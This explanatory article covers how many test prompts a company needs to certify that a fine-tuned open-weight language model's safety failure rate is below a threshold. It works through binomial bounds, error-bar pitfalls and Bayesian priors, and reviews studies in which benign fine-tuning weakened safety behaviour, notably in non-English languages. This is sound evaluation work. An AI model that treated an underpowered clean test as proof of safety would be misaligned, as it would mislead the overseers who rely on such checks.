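# How few examples can certify a locally fine-tuned model as safe enough

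## What a team with a small test set is trying to show

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples, so that it does one job better or answers in a preferred style. Many companies fine-tune open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. The extra training can weaken the original developer's safety training, so a careful team checks the model again before release, usually with a few dozen to a few hundred prompts. A person, or more often another model, marks each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and the team uses the number of unacceptable answers to decide whether the model is safe enough. How much the team can conclude statistically from that number depends heavily on what it wants to claim.

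A hypothetical company has fine-tuned an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters to answer customer-support questions. It expects 10,000 messages a day in five languages, which account for 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 percent of the traffic. It has 300 test prompts and will tolerate a failure rate of 1 percent.

The company probably did not retrain all 8 billion parameters. The usual shortcut is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices for each layer it adapts (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*). Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. If the team chooses a rank of 16, LoRA trains a 4,096-by-16 matrix B and a 16-by-4,096 matrix A. The layer then uses W + BA, up to a scaling factor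 on BA. Together, B and A hold 131,072 numbers, about 0.8 percent as many as W.

The base model is the model as it stood before the team's own fine-tuning, with the developer's safety training intact. (Researchers also use the phrase for a model that has had no instruction or safety training at all, which is a different thing.)

### Why harmless data calls for a re-check

Training on harmless examples can make a model more dangerous, which was more surprising than the same effect from harmful ones. The classic reference is Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* According to the summary in Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat both gave more harmful answers on average after training on Alpaca and Dolly, two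 general-purpose collections of instructions and answers. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites evidence that just 100 harmless examples can degrade safety severely.

Researchers have only a partial explanation. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on its own answers to the questions from Dolly and Alpaca. The model was much less harmful than after training on the original answers, which suggests that the new content or format of the data is responsible, rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) replaced the changes that fine-tuning had made to a model's weights with random changes of the same size. The real changes had raised the share of Korean answers flagged as unsafe by 14.1 points, while the two random versions changed it by +0.3 and −0.3. So the direction of the change matters, and a team can't infer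 from an adapter's small size that it is safe.

Later work also shows that the effect varies with the model and the data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics. By the end of training the smallest, Llama-1B, had become more harmful, Qwen-4B less so, and two 8-billion-parameter models, including Llama-3.1-8B, were about where they had started. Yet *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a substantial rise in harmfulness for Llama-3.1-8B after a single pass over Dolly. The two experiments differ in training data, settings and test prompts, so they do not contradict each other. But the invented company cannot tell from published results whether fine-tuning has made its own 8-billion-parameter model more harmful.

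Language is another source of variation. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on versions of the same 1,000 harmless examples in nine languages. Gemma-3-4B-IT's results on English tests hardly changed after English training, but after Portuguese training it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before.

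Nikkumbh and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the company's situation, with a business building a multilingual support assistant in mind. They trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic safety classifier flagged 5.2 percent of the model's Korean answers to attack prompts before training and 17.9 percent after. They detected no change in English, so a company that re-checked the model only in English would have missed the problem. Three native Korean readers from outside the team confirmed a rise in Korean, but only about 40 to 75 percent as large as the classifier reported. Leaving the Korean examples out of the training data did not prevent the rise.

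These percentages come from prompts written to provoke harmful answers, while most people who write to a support desk want ordinary help, such as a refund. The percentages are a reason for the company to test its model, but not an estimate of its own failure rate.

### Failure rates, samples and two kinds of error

A failure is an answer that breaks a safety rule the team set before the test, for example by revealing another customer's data or giving dangerous instructions. The team scores each answer yes or no. The failure rate, p, is the probability that the model fails on a prompt drawn from a stated population. For the company, the natural population is the messages its customers will send. The same model would have a different and probably much higher p on a population of attack prompts.

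Nobody can observe p, so the company has to infer it from the number of failures among 300 prompts. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Three failures in 300 prompts is evidence about tomorrow's 10,000 messages if the 300 are a random sample, meaning that they were picked by chance and every message in the population was equally likely to be selected. Prompts that an engineer made up are not a random sample, however clever they are.

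Even a random sample can mislead by luck. Suppose the model's true failure rate is 1 percent. The company should expect three failures in 300 prompts, but it may see five, or one, or none. The probability of seeing none is 0.99 to the power of 300, or 4.9 percent. If the company certifies a model only when all 300 answers pass, it will certify a model with a 1 percent failure rate about one time in twenty, and a worse model less often. The term "95 percent confidence" describes how often the procedure goes wrong over many uses, but it is easily mistaken for a 95 percent probability that this particular model is safe.

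The company can certify a model whose failure rate is at or above the threshold, which is called false certification, or reject a model that is safe enough. The rule above makes false certification unlikely but often rejects safe models. A model that fails on 0.5 percent of messages, half of what the company tolerates, passes only 22 percent of the time, and one that fails on 0.1 percent passes 74 percent of the time. These figures are the test's power, the probability that it certifies a model that is safe enough. With 300 prompts, the company can increase power only by accepting a higher risk of false certification, but a larger test set can improve both.

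### What counts as safe enough

All of this requires a threshold failure rate, written p0, which can't be derived from statistics. Even a 1% threshold allows 100 failures a day at 10,000 messages a day, or 36,500 a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. A hundred rude remarks a day would be embarrassing, but a product that encourages self-harm that often should be kept off the market.

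Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lets each organisation choose its own threshold. Its voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), ask organisations to set the threshold before testing begins, so that nobody adjusts it to fit the results. Organisations may still change it later if they justify and document the change. For content such as child sexual abuse material, IMDA sets the threshold at zero failures on the test set, but acknowledges that the application may still produce such content in edge cases.

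The guidelines also describe Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, which by default requires 95 percent of responses to be safe. Litmus uses prompts designed to provoke bad answers, so the 5 percent failure rate it allows isn't the same as failing on 5 percent of ordinary messages, which would be 500 failures a day for the company. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless the team states which population of messages it applies to.

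### Three different claims

"We tested it and it is safe" can stand for at least three claims, and each needs its own test:

- *The failure rate is below the threshold.* The team needs an upper bound on p, and for a threshold of 1 percent about 300 random prompts without a single failure are just enough.
- *Fine-tuning did not make the model worse.* The team needs to run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same prompts and compare the cases where only one of them fails, so the number of prompts depends on how often the two disagree and how small a rise the team wants to catch.
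- *No group of users is badly served.* The team needs a separate sample for every group, which for five languages and a 1 percent threshold in each comes to about 1,500 prompts.

IMDA's guidelines touch on all of them. IMDA asks for thresholds, expects an application to be at least as safe as its base model, and recommends breaking results down by category.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. If the base model fails on 0.1 percent of messages and the fine-tuned model on 0.8 percent, the company meets its threshold even though failures have risen from 10 a day to 80. If the rates are 3 percent before and 2 percent after, fine-tuning has improved the model, but it still fails twice as often as the company allows.

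An average can similarly hide a high failure rate in a small group. Suppose the assistant fails on 10 percent of messages in one of the two smallest languages and on 0.4 percent of everything else. Out of 10,000 messages, it fails on 50 of the 500 in that language and 38 of the other 9,500. The overall rate is 0.88 percent, which is under the threshold despite the 10 percent rate in that language. If the company divides its 300 test prompts in proportion to traffic, the language gets 15 of them, and there is a 21 percent chance that all 15 answers pass and the test misses the problem.

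### How many prompts current guidance recommends

Practitioners often work with a few dozen cases. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures a great start, because each change early in development tends to have a large effect, which a small sample can detect. Anthropic adds that more mature systems may need larger suites to detect smaller effects. In its developer documentation, Anthropic prefers many automatically graded questions to a few graded by hand.

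IMDA says there is no "magic number" but suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, recommend reading at least 100 records of real sessions to learn how an application fails. They advise using 100 to 200 labelled examples per type of failure to build and check an automatic judge. They also note that the sets teams run repeatedly often grow to 100 or more.

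This is sensible advice for finding problems and noticing when something has broken, but certifying a low failure rate is harder. The company ought to reject a model that fails on exactly 1 percent of prompts. The table shows the chance that such a model gets through a random sample of each size without a failure.

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of no failures at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting suite, Anthropic | 20 to 50 | 82% to 61% |
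| Narrow topic, IMDA | 30 to 50 | 74% to 61% |
| Wider topic, IMDA | 100 to 200 | 37% to 13% |
| The invented company | 300 | 4.9% |

The company should therefore expect a clean result on 50 prompts even from a model it ought to reject. The real situation may be better or worse than the table suggests, because a test suite built from past failures is harder than ordinary traffic and is not a random sample.

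International guidance leaves the number of test examples to the evaluator. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to balance statistical power against budget, and to assess power with a power analysis, which calculates how likely a test of a given size is to detect an effect of a given size. It builds on draft US guidance that NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and addressed to companies that deploy models as well as those that develop them. However, the NAAIMES guidance mostly covers tests of capability. It excludes refusal testing and evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and a safety re-check after fine-tuning is usually one or the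 other.

A team should check the arithmetic when official guidance gives a sample size for a confidence level. A footnote in IMDA's guidelines gives roughly 10,000 prompts as the number needed to detect a 0.01 percent failure rate with 99.99 percent confidence. At that failure rate, 10,000 random prompts would produce at least one failure only about 63 percent of the time. Reaching 99.99 percent takes about 92,000 prompts.

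## Upper bounds on a failure rate from a fixed test

The calculation that corrects IMDA's footnote starts from a known failure rate and works out how often a test of a given size would find no failures. The company will instead have a test result and need to work out how high the failure rate could be.

### A test with no failures

Suppose the company draws n prompts at random and the model passes all of them. A model with failure rate p passes one prompt with probability 1 − p, so it passes n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)^n. That probability shrinks as p grows. At some value of p it reaches 5 percent, and the team rules out every rate above that value, because a model that bad would rarely have produced a clean test. The value is the upper bound, U:

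(1 − U)^n = 0.05, which gives U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 prompts, the 300th root of 0.05 is 0.99006, so U is 0.994 percent, just under the company's 1 percent threshold. With 298 prompts, U would be 1.0002 percent, just over it. The smallest test that can certify the model therefore has 299 prompts.

The bound can be estimated without a calculator. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When U is small, ln(1 − U) is very close to −U, so U is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand called this the "rule of three" in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Fifty clean prompts give an upper bound of about 3/50, or 6 percent, where the exact formula gives 5.8. The approximation is always slightly too high, which makes it cautious, but even at 20 prompts the difference is only about one percentage point (15 percent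 against 14).

In one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples, an established contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8 percent, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. So 167 patients without a serious reaction are too few to show that the new agent is as safe as the old one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) returns to this example. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which had recorded a blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the upper bound ran from 0.4 percent to 12 percent of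 operations.

To plan a test, a team solves the same equation for n, which gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p0) clean prompts, rounded up. Engineers have long used this formula to plan tests of components, and it appears in ASTM's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021).

| Threshold | Clean prompts for 95% confidence | Clean prompts for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
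| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent takes about 50 percent more prompts, while dividing the failure-rate threshold by ten takes ten times as many. These numbers do not depend on the kind of failure being tested. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the same 2,995 for a detector of AI-written text, as the number of human-written documents it must clear without a false alarm to support a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent.

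The percentages for reliability and confidence are easy to swap. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a manual for statisticians at the US Army Research Laboratory, tells an imagined client that 29 runs without a failure are enough for 95 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence. They are actually enough for 90 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence. The client needs 45 runs without a failure for 95 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence, as a worked example in the ASTM guide confirms.

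A test can also be too small for any model to pass. If the company had only 200 prompts, a perfect score would leave the upper bound at 1.5 percent, so no result could certify the model at 1 percent. The same is true of every suite size in the practitioners' guidance, which ranges from 20 to 200 prompts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find a similar problem in evaluations of frontier models. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, they treat the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability as a claim that its success rate is below a threshold. Several widely cited evaluations that reported no such capability were, they find, statistically underpowered for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied.

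### When the model fails once or twice

Suppose instead that one of the company's 300 answers is a failure. The zero-failure formula no longer applies, but the reasoning behind it does. The team now looks for the failure rate at which a result this good *or better* would occur only 5 percent of the time. For k failures in n prompts, that means adding up the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k failures:

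Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × U^j × (1 − U)^(n − j) = 0.05

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n prompts fail. The solution is called the Clopper-Pearson bound, after the two statisticians who published the method in 1934. Collins derives it by testing every candidate failure rate against the data and keeping those the test does not reject. The bound equals the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which Excel computes with BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k).

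For the company's 300 prompts, the upper bound is 0.99 percent with no failures, 1.57 percent with one, 2.08 percent with two and 2.56 percent with three. A model that fails once therefore misses the threshold, even though its observed failure rate is only 0.33 percent. The test is this strict because a model with a true failure rate of 1 percent has a 4.9 percent chance of no failures in 300 prompts and a 14.9 percent chance of exactly one. If the company accepted either result, it would certify such a model about one time in five.

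A team that wants to tolerate failures needs a larger test, and it must decide how many to allow before testing starts. At a 1 percent threshold, allowing one failure takes 473 prompts, two takes 628, and three takes 773. The first tolerated failure adds 174 prompts, the second 155, and the third 145.

Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, used both the 299 and the 473 plan. Lee had attached a small trained component to a 0.8-billion-parameter language model so that it could follow long streams of events, and wanted to show that it read at least 99 percent of streams without error. Each stream held 43,687 events, and one misread event made the whole stream a failure. The system passed 299 of 299 streams, which narrowly met the target. Lee then repeated the test on a fresh machine with 299 new streams, and the system passed 298. That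 put the upper bound on its failure rate at 1.58 percent, which missed the target. Lee then planned a separate test with 473 new streams and one allowed failure. The system passed 472, which again narrowly met the target.

Lee does not know what caused the misread event, and the change of machine may have played a part. But chance alone could easily produce such a reversal. A system that fails on 0.2 percent of streams, a fifth of what the target allows, would process 299 streams without a failure only 55 percent of the time. Lee kept the samples separate and reported each one. Adding 174 streams to the failed test and counting all 473 together would have been a different procedure with a higher error rate, because the decision to continue would have depended on the first result.

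### Why the usual error bars fail

Many evaluation reports give an average plus or minus two standard errors. For yes-or-no results, the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share of failures among n examples. The central limit theorem justifies this range, because the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve even when the individual results do not.

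With no failures, p̂ is zero, so the standard error is also zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. This happens whether the test has 300 prompts or three, so even a three-prompt interval, taken literally, would imply that the model never fails.

One failure in 300 gives an interval that is less absurd but more dangerous in practice. The estimate is 0.33 percent and two standard errors are 0.67 percentage points, so the interval runs from −0.33 percent, which is impossible, to 0.999 percent. The upper end is just below the 1 percent threshold, so a team that relied on it would release the model, although the exact upper bound is 1.57 percent. A team that followed this rule would believe it had at most a 5 percent chance of certifying a model that fails 1 percent of the time, when the actual chance would be 20 percent.

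Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. The textbook 95 percent interval contained it 92.5 percent of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also fell below 95 percent. Like the textbook interval, it shrinks to zero width when no failures are observed, because resampling 300 passes can only produce passes.

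The 92.5 percent figure is an average over true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, most of which are far from the rates that matter for safety. At a true failure rate of 1 percent, a test with 100 prompts has a 37 percent chance of producing no failures. When that happens, the textbook interval shrinks to zero width at zero, so it contains the true rate at most 63 percent of the time. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1997 paper by Jovanovic and Zalenski, who warned emergency physicians that normal approximations can fail for rare events and recommended exact intervals or the rule of three.

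Bowyer and colleagues, however, prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, as the replacement. They consider Clopper-Pearson too conservative, meaning that its intervals are wider than necessary. Wilson's method still uses the bell curve, but it computes the standard error at each candidate failure rate instead of at the observed one, so the interval doesn't shrink to zero width when the observed rate is zero. For a clean test, the one-sided 95 percent Wilson bound is 2.706/(n + 2.706), where 2.706 is the square of 1.645, the bell curve's one-sided 95 percent point. After 300 clean prompts, the Wilson bound is 0.89 percent, against 0.99 percent from Clopper-Pearson. Using Wilson would let the company certify at 1 percent with only 268 clean prompts.

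A model with a true failure rate of 1 percent passes all 268 prompts 6.8 percent of the time, so the team's risk of false certification is higher than the 5 percent it has stated. Bowyer and colleagues want intervals that are right about 95 percent of the time across the whole range of rates a benchmark might produce, and Wilson does well by that standard. But a team that certifies a model cares about the error at one particular rate, its threshold, and only Clopper-Pearson guarantees that this error is at most 5 percent. The company should run the 31 extra prompts needed for this guarantee.

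Software can cause a smaller error in the other direction. The SciPy function that Bowyer and colleagues recommend returns a two-sided interval by default, which leaves 2.5 percent on each side. After 300 clean prompts, the upper end of the exact interval is 1.22 percent, so the company might conclude that the model missed the 1 percent threshold. The upper end falls below 1 percent only after 368 clean prompts. The company should use the one-sided bound because it is asking only whether the failure rate is too high.

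### How often a good model passes

A zero-failure test also rejects many good models. A model that fails a tenth as often as the company allows passes all 299 prompts only 74 percent of the time. To pass 90 percent of the time, a model needs a failure rate of about 0.035 percent, or 1/28 of the threshold. At 10,000 messages a day, that model would fail three or four times a day, while the company would accept nearly a hundred failures.

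Larger tests that allow a few failures are less likely to reject good models. Each of the four plans below has at most a 5 percent chance of certifying a model whose failure rate is 1 percent or higher.

| Failures allowed | Prompts | Model with p = 0.5% passes | Model with p = 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

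Which plan is worth the money depends on the failure rate the team expects. If it expects a rate near 0.1 percent, the 473-prompt plan seems worth it, because 174 more prompts cut the chance of wrongly rejecting the model from 26 percent to 8 percent. If it expects a rate near 0.5 percent, none of the four plans is much use, because a test needs about 2,550 prompts, with up to 17 failures allowed, to pass such a model 90 percent of the time.

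The number of allowed failures must be a whole number, so adding prompts can make a good model less likely to pass. Suppose the company pays for 100 more prompts and tests 400. It still can't allow a failure, because a model with a 1 percent failure rate would then pass about 9 percent of the time. Requiring zero failures on the longer test reduces the risk of false certification from 5 percent to under 2, but it also reduces the chance that a model with a 0.5 percent failure rate passes, from 22 percent to 13. That chance keeps falling as the company adds prompts, until the test reaches 473 prompts and can allow one failure.

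If a model misses the bound, the company can't certify it, but this doesn't show that the model is unsafe. One failure in 300 is what a model with a failure rate of 0.33 percent would produce on average, and it is compatible with failure rates from very small up to 1.57 percent.

### What a clean run on a public suite would mean

Teams often re-check a fine-tuned model with a public collection of harmful requests instead of their own prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined how much a perfect score on eight such suites would show. The calculation again uses (1 − p)^n, the probability that a model with failure rate p passes every prompt in the suite. The table applies it to five of the eight suites.

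| Suite | Prompts | Clean run if p = 1% | Clean run if p = 0.1% | Upper bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.14% |

Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 1 percent threshold, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1 percent. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would more likely than not get a perfect score on AdvBench, and a model that fails on one in 10,000 would get a perfect score on the 2,100 questions of the SafetyBench subset 81 percent of the time. Kaur argues from these numbers that a perfect score on an ordinary suite is strong evidence against common kinds of failure but almost no evidence against rare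 and catastrophic ones. In Kaur's view, it is therefore a mistake to dismiss safety benchmarks as nearly worthless, as some critics do, and also a mistake to rely on them to rule out rare catastrophes.

The failure rates in these calculations are assumptions, and Kaur did not run any models. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests used to check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam, so a "failure" on either is not a harmful answer to a user. For suites of attacks, the upper bound applies to attacks of that kind, and applying it to the company's customers requires a further assumption. The calculation also treats the prompts as independent, but a suite full of near-duplicates provides less information than the same number of independent prompts.

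Developers could report such bounds with almost no extra work, since they need only the number of failures and the number of prompts. Kaur looked through nine public documents about frontier models and found only one result that gave both numbers exactly for a yes-or-no measure of harm. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. From those two numbers, Kaur calculated an exact two-sided 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the rate per prompt.

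### What the 95 percent refers to

Passing all 299 prompts does not mean this particular model has a 95 percent chance of having a failure rate below the threshold, as an example with two hypothetical developers shows.

The first developer is careless, and each of its 1,000 models has a failure rate of exactly 1 percent. It tests each model on a fresh set of 299 prompts. About 50 models pass, and all 50 certificates are wrong. The second developer is careful, and each of its 1,000 models has a failure rate of 0.1 percent. About 741 pass, and all of their certificates are right. The chance that a certified model is too dangerous is therefore 100 percent at the first company and zero at the second, even though both used the same test at the same confidence level.

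Under Bowyer and colleagues' definition of a confidence interval, if a team repeated the sampling many times, 95 percent of the intervals it computed would contain the true rate. Any single interval either contains the true rate or does not. *Two Conformal Constructions* adds that the bound does not predict zero errors in use, and a model that has just passed could still fail dozens of times on its first day.

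So the company can truthfully write that a model with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would pass its test at most one time in twenty, and that this model passed. To give the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below 1 percent, the company would also have to state how common good and bad models were before the test. That information differs between the careful developer and the careless one, and Bayesian methods include it in the calculation.

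## Prior evidence and the cost of a wrong decision

Suppose a buyer receives a fine-tuned model and doesn't know whether the careful developer or the careless one made it. If each supplies half of the models on the market, about 741 good models pass the 299-prompt test for every 50 bad ones, so 94 percent of the models that pass are good. If the careful developer supplies only one model in ten, that share falls to 62 percent on the same test. Bayes' theorem generalises this calculation. It combines the probabilities someone held before the test (the prior) with the result to give the probabilities they should hold afterwards (the posterior).

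### Priors as imaginary test results

A real model's failure rate could be anything between 0 and 1, so the prior has to spread probability over that whole range. The usual choice is a beta distribution, whose density at p is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). It is convenient because observing k failures in n prompts just changes Beta(a, b) to Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The parameters a and b can therefore be read as failures and passes already on record, and *Hi3+3* (2020), a design for dose-finding trials, counts a beta prior as a + b observations.

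The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every failure rate p as equally likely. After n clean prompts the posterior is Beta(1, n + 1), and the probability that p is below 1 percent is 1 − 0.99^(n + 1). This reaches 95 percent at 298 prompts, one fewer than the exact frequentist bound requires. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) found the same one-test difference when they compared the two methods for self-driving cars, where each mile driven is a test.

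The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is another common choice for people who want to assume little. It requires only 191 clean prompts (a standard approximation gives 192), 107 fewer than the uniform prior. The difference comes entirely from the Jeffreys prior's assumption that low failure rates are more likely. Before any testing, it gives a 6.4 percent chance that the failure rate is below 1 percent, compared with 1 percent under the uniform prior. For failure rates below 0.1 percent, the chance is twenty times as high as under the uniform prior. A model that fails on exactly 1 percent of prompts has a 15 percent chance of passing all 191, so a team using the Jeffreys prior accepts about three times the usual risk of certifying such a model.

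Neither prior is a believable description of a support assistant, since both give even odds that it fails on more than half of its messages. The company might prefer Beta(1, 199), which has an average failure rate of 0.5 percent and would require only 100 clean prompts. Beta(1, 299) would require none, because it already puts 95 percent of the probability below the threshold.

Choosing a prior lets the company answer questions that a confidence bound leaves open, such as how likely the model's failure rate is to be below 1 percent. If the model fails once in 300 prompts, a uniform prior puts that probability at 80 percent. The company can also predict how soon the model is likely to fail after release. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that someone who starts with no useful beliefs about a program and sees it run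 without failure for some period should give it a 50:50 chance of running that long again. Similarly, with a uniform prior, 300 prompts without a failure imply even odds of a failure within the next 301 messages, or about 43 minutes of traffic.

### Borrowing from the base model's record

The most obvious source of prior evidence is an earlier test of the base model. The company could treat those results as if they came from the fine-tuned model, ignore them, or give them partial weight. The standard way to give them partial weight is Ibrahim and Chen's power prior (2000), which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1, called the discount. For yes-or-no results, this means each old prompt counts as a fraction of a new one. According to *From priors to performance* (2026), a team with several old data sets can give each its own discount.

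Suppose the base model had passed 1,000 random customer messages without a failure. Starting from a uniform prior, the company would need the fine-tuned model to pass the following number of prompts, also without a failure. The last column gives the chance that the model would pass them all even if fine-tuning had raised its failure rate to 1 percent.

| Discount | Old results count as | New clean prompts needed | Chance that a model with p = 1% passes |
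|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 298 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 198 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 98 | 37% |
| 0.3 | 300 | 0 | 100% |

So a discount of 0.3, which may sound cautious, lets the company release the model without testing it at all.

*The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) says that how to choose the discount has been an open problem since the method appeared. It derives an optimum that gives old data full weight when they are fully compatible with the new. Another approach is to estimate the discount from the data. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved that as data accumulate, the estimated weight on the old data goes to zero if the old and new results differ at all, but does not go to one if they agree. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) also found that this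 pattern holds approximately for yes-or-no data. This caution seems appropriate, but it depends on having enough data to detect a difference. With 98 new prompts, a model that has deteriorated to a 1 percent failure rate will get a perfect score more than a third of the time, and its results will then look fully compatible with the base model's.

A more basic objection is that the old results measured the model's safety behaviour before fine-tuning, and the company is testing again because fine-tuning may have changed that behaviour. In the experiment by Nikkumbh and colleagues, harmless training data made a model less safe in Korean, so the base model's Korean results would have been evidence about behaviour the fine-tuned model no longer had. Borrowing would be easier to defend if the company had before-and-after results from many similar fine-tuning runs and could estimate how much the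 failure rate usually changes. Without them, a discount of zero, under which the old results count for nothing, seems the only safe choice for an upper bound.

### Taking the worst prior that fits a partial belief

A beta prior also requires the company to state more than it knows. The company may have reason to be 90 percent sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1 percent, but no view on how the probability is distributed on either side of that figure. Zhao and colleagues warn that when a test finds few or no failures, the conclusion is very sensitive to these invented details. Their alternative is conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers including Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and Zhao have developed for systems such as nuclear reactor protection. The assessor states only the partial belief, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable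 answer.

For a clean test, the worst prior has just two points. The 90 percent sits at exactly 0.1 percent, the highest failure rate the belief allows. The remaining 10 percent sits just above 1 percent, where a bad model has the best chance of slipping through. After n clean prompts, the probability that the model meets the threshold is at least

0.9 × 0.999^n / (0.9 × 0.999^n + 0.1 × 0.99^n)

which reaches 95 percent at 83 prompts. With a weaker starting belief the number rises quickly. Someone who is 50 percent sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1 percent needs 326 clean prompts, and someone who is 10 percent sure needs 569. Below about 56 percent, the method asks for more than the 299 of the ordinary test. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. To show that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the classical method needs 275 million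 miles without a fatality. Their method needs 69 million for an assessor who is already 90 percent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than that, and 476 million for one who is 10 percent sure.

Which prior is worst depends on the claim being assessed. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the worst prior for the claim that software will handle its next m requests without failing. This prior differs from the worst prior for an upper bound. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing one claim's worst prior for another claim can give an answer that is too optimistic.

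The same approach makes borrowing evidence from an earlier system more rigorous. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, asked what an assessor may conclude about a new system from the record of an old one. Even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, using the old system's distribution of failure rates as the prior for the new one is optimistic, though it seems cautious. In one of their examples, the old system's failure rate averages 0.1 percent, and the new system then passes 10,000 tests. Using the old distribution as the prior gives an expected failure rate of about 0.008 percent, while the true worst case is 0.014 percent. The old distribution puts some probability on very high failure rates, which passing tests soon rules out. A new system that is merely no worse could instead have a moderately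 high rate, which takes more tests to rule out.

Nobody can be certain that a fine-tuned model is no worse than its base. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to an assessor who is only fairly confident of this, and the company can use their formula directly. Suppose the company is 90 percent sure that the base model's failure rate is at most 0.1 percent, and the base model has passed 300 prompts. The fine-tuned model must then pass 56 prompts without a failure if the company is 95 percent sure that fine-tuning did not make it worse, 223 if it is 80 percent sure, and 385 if it is 50 percent sure. In the last case, the company would do better to ignore the base model's results and run the ordinary test.

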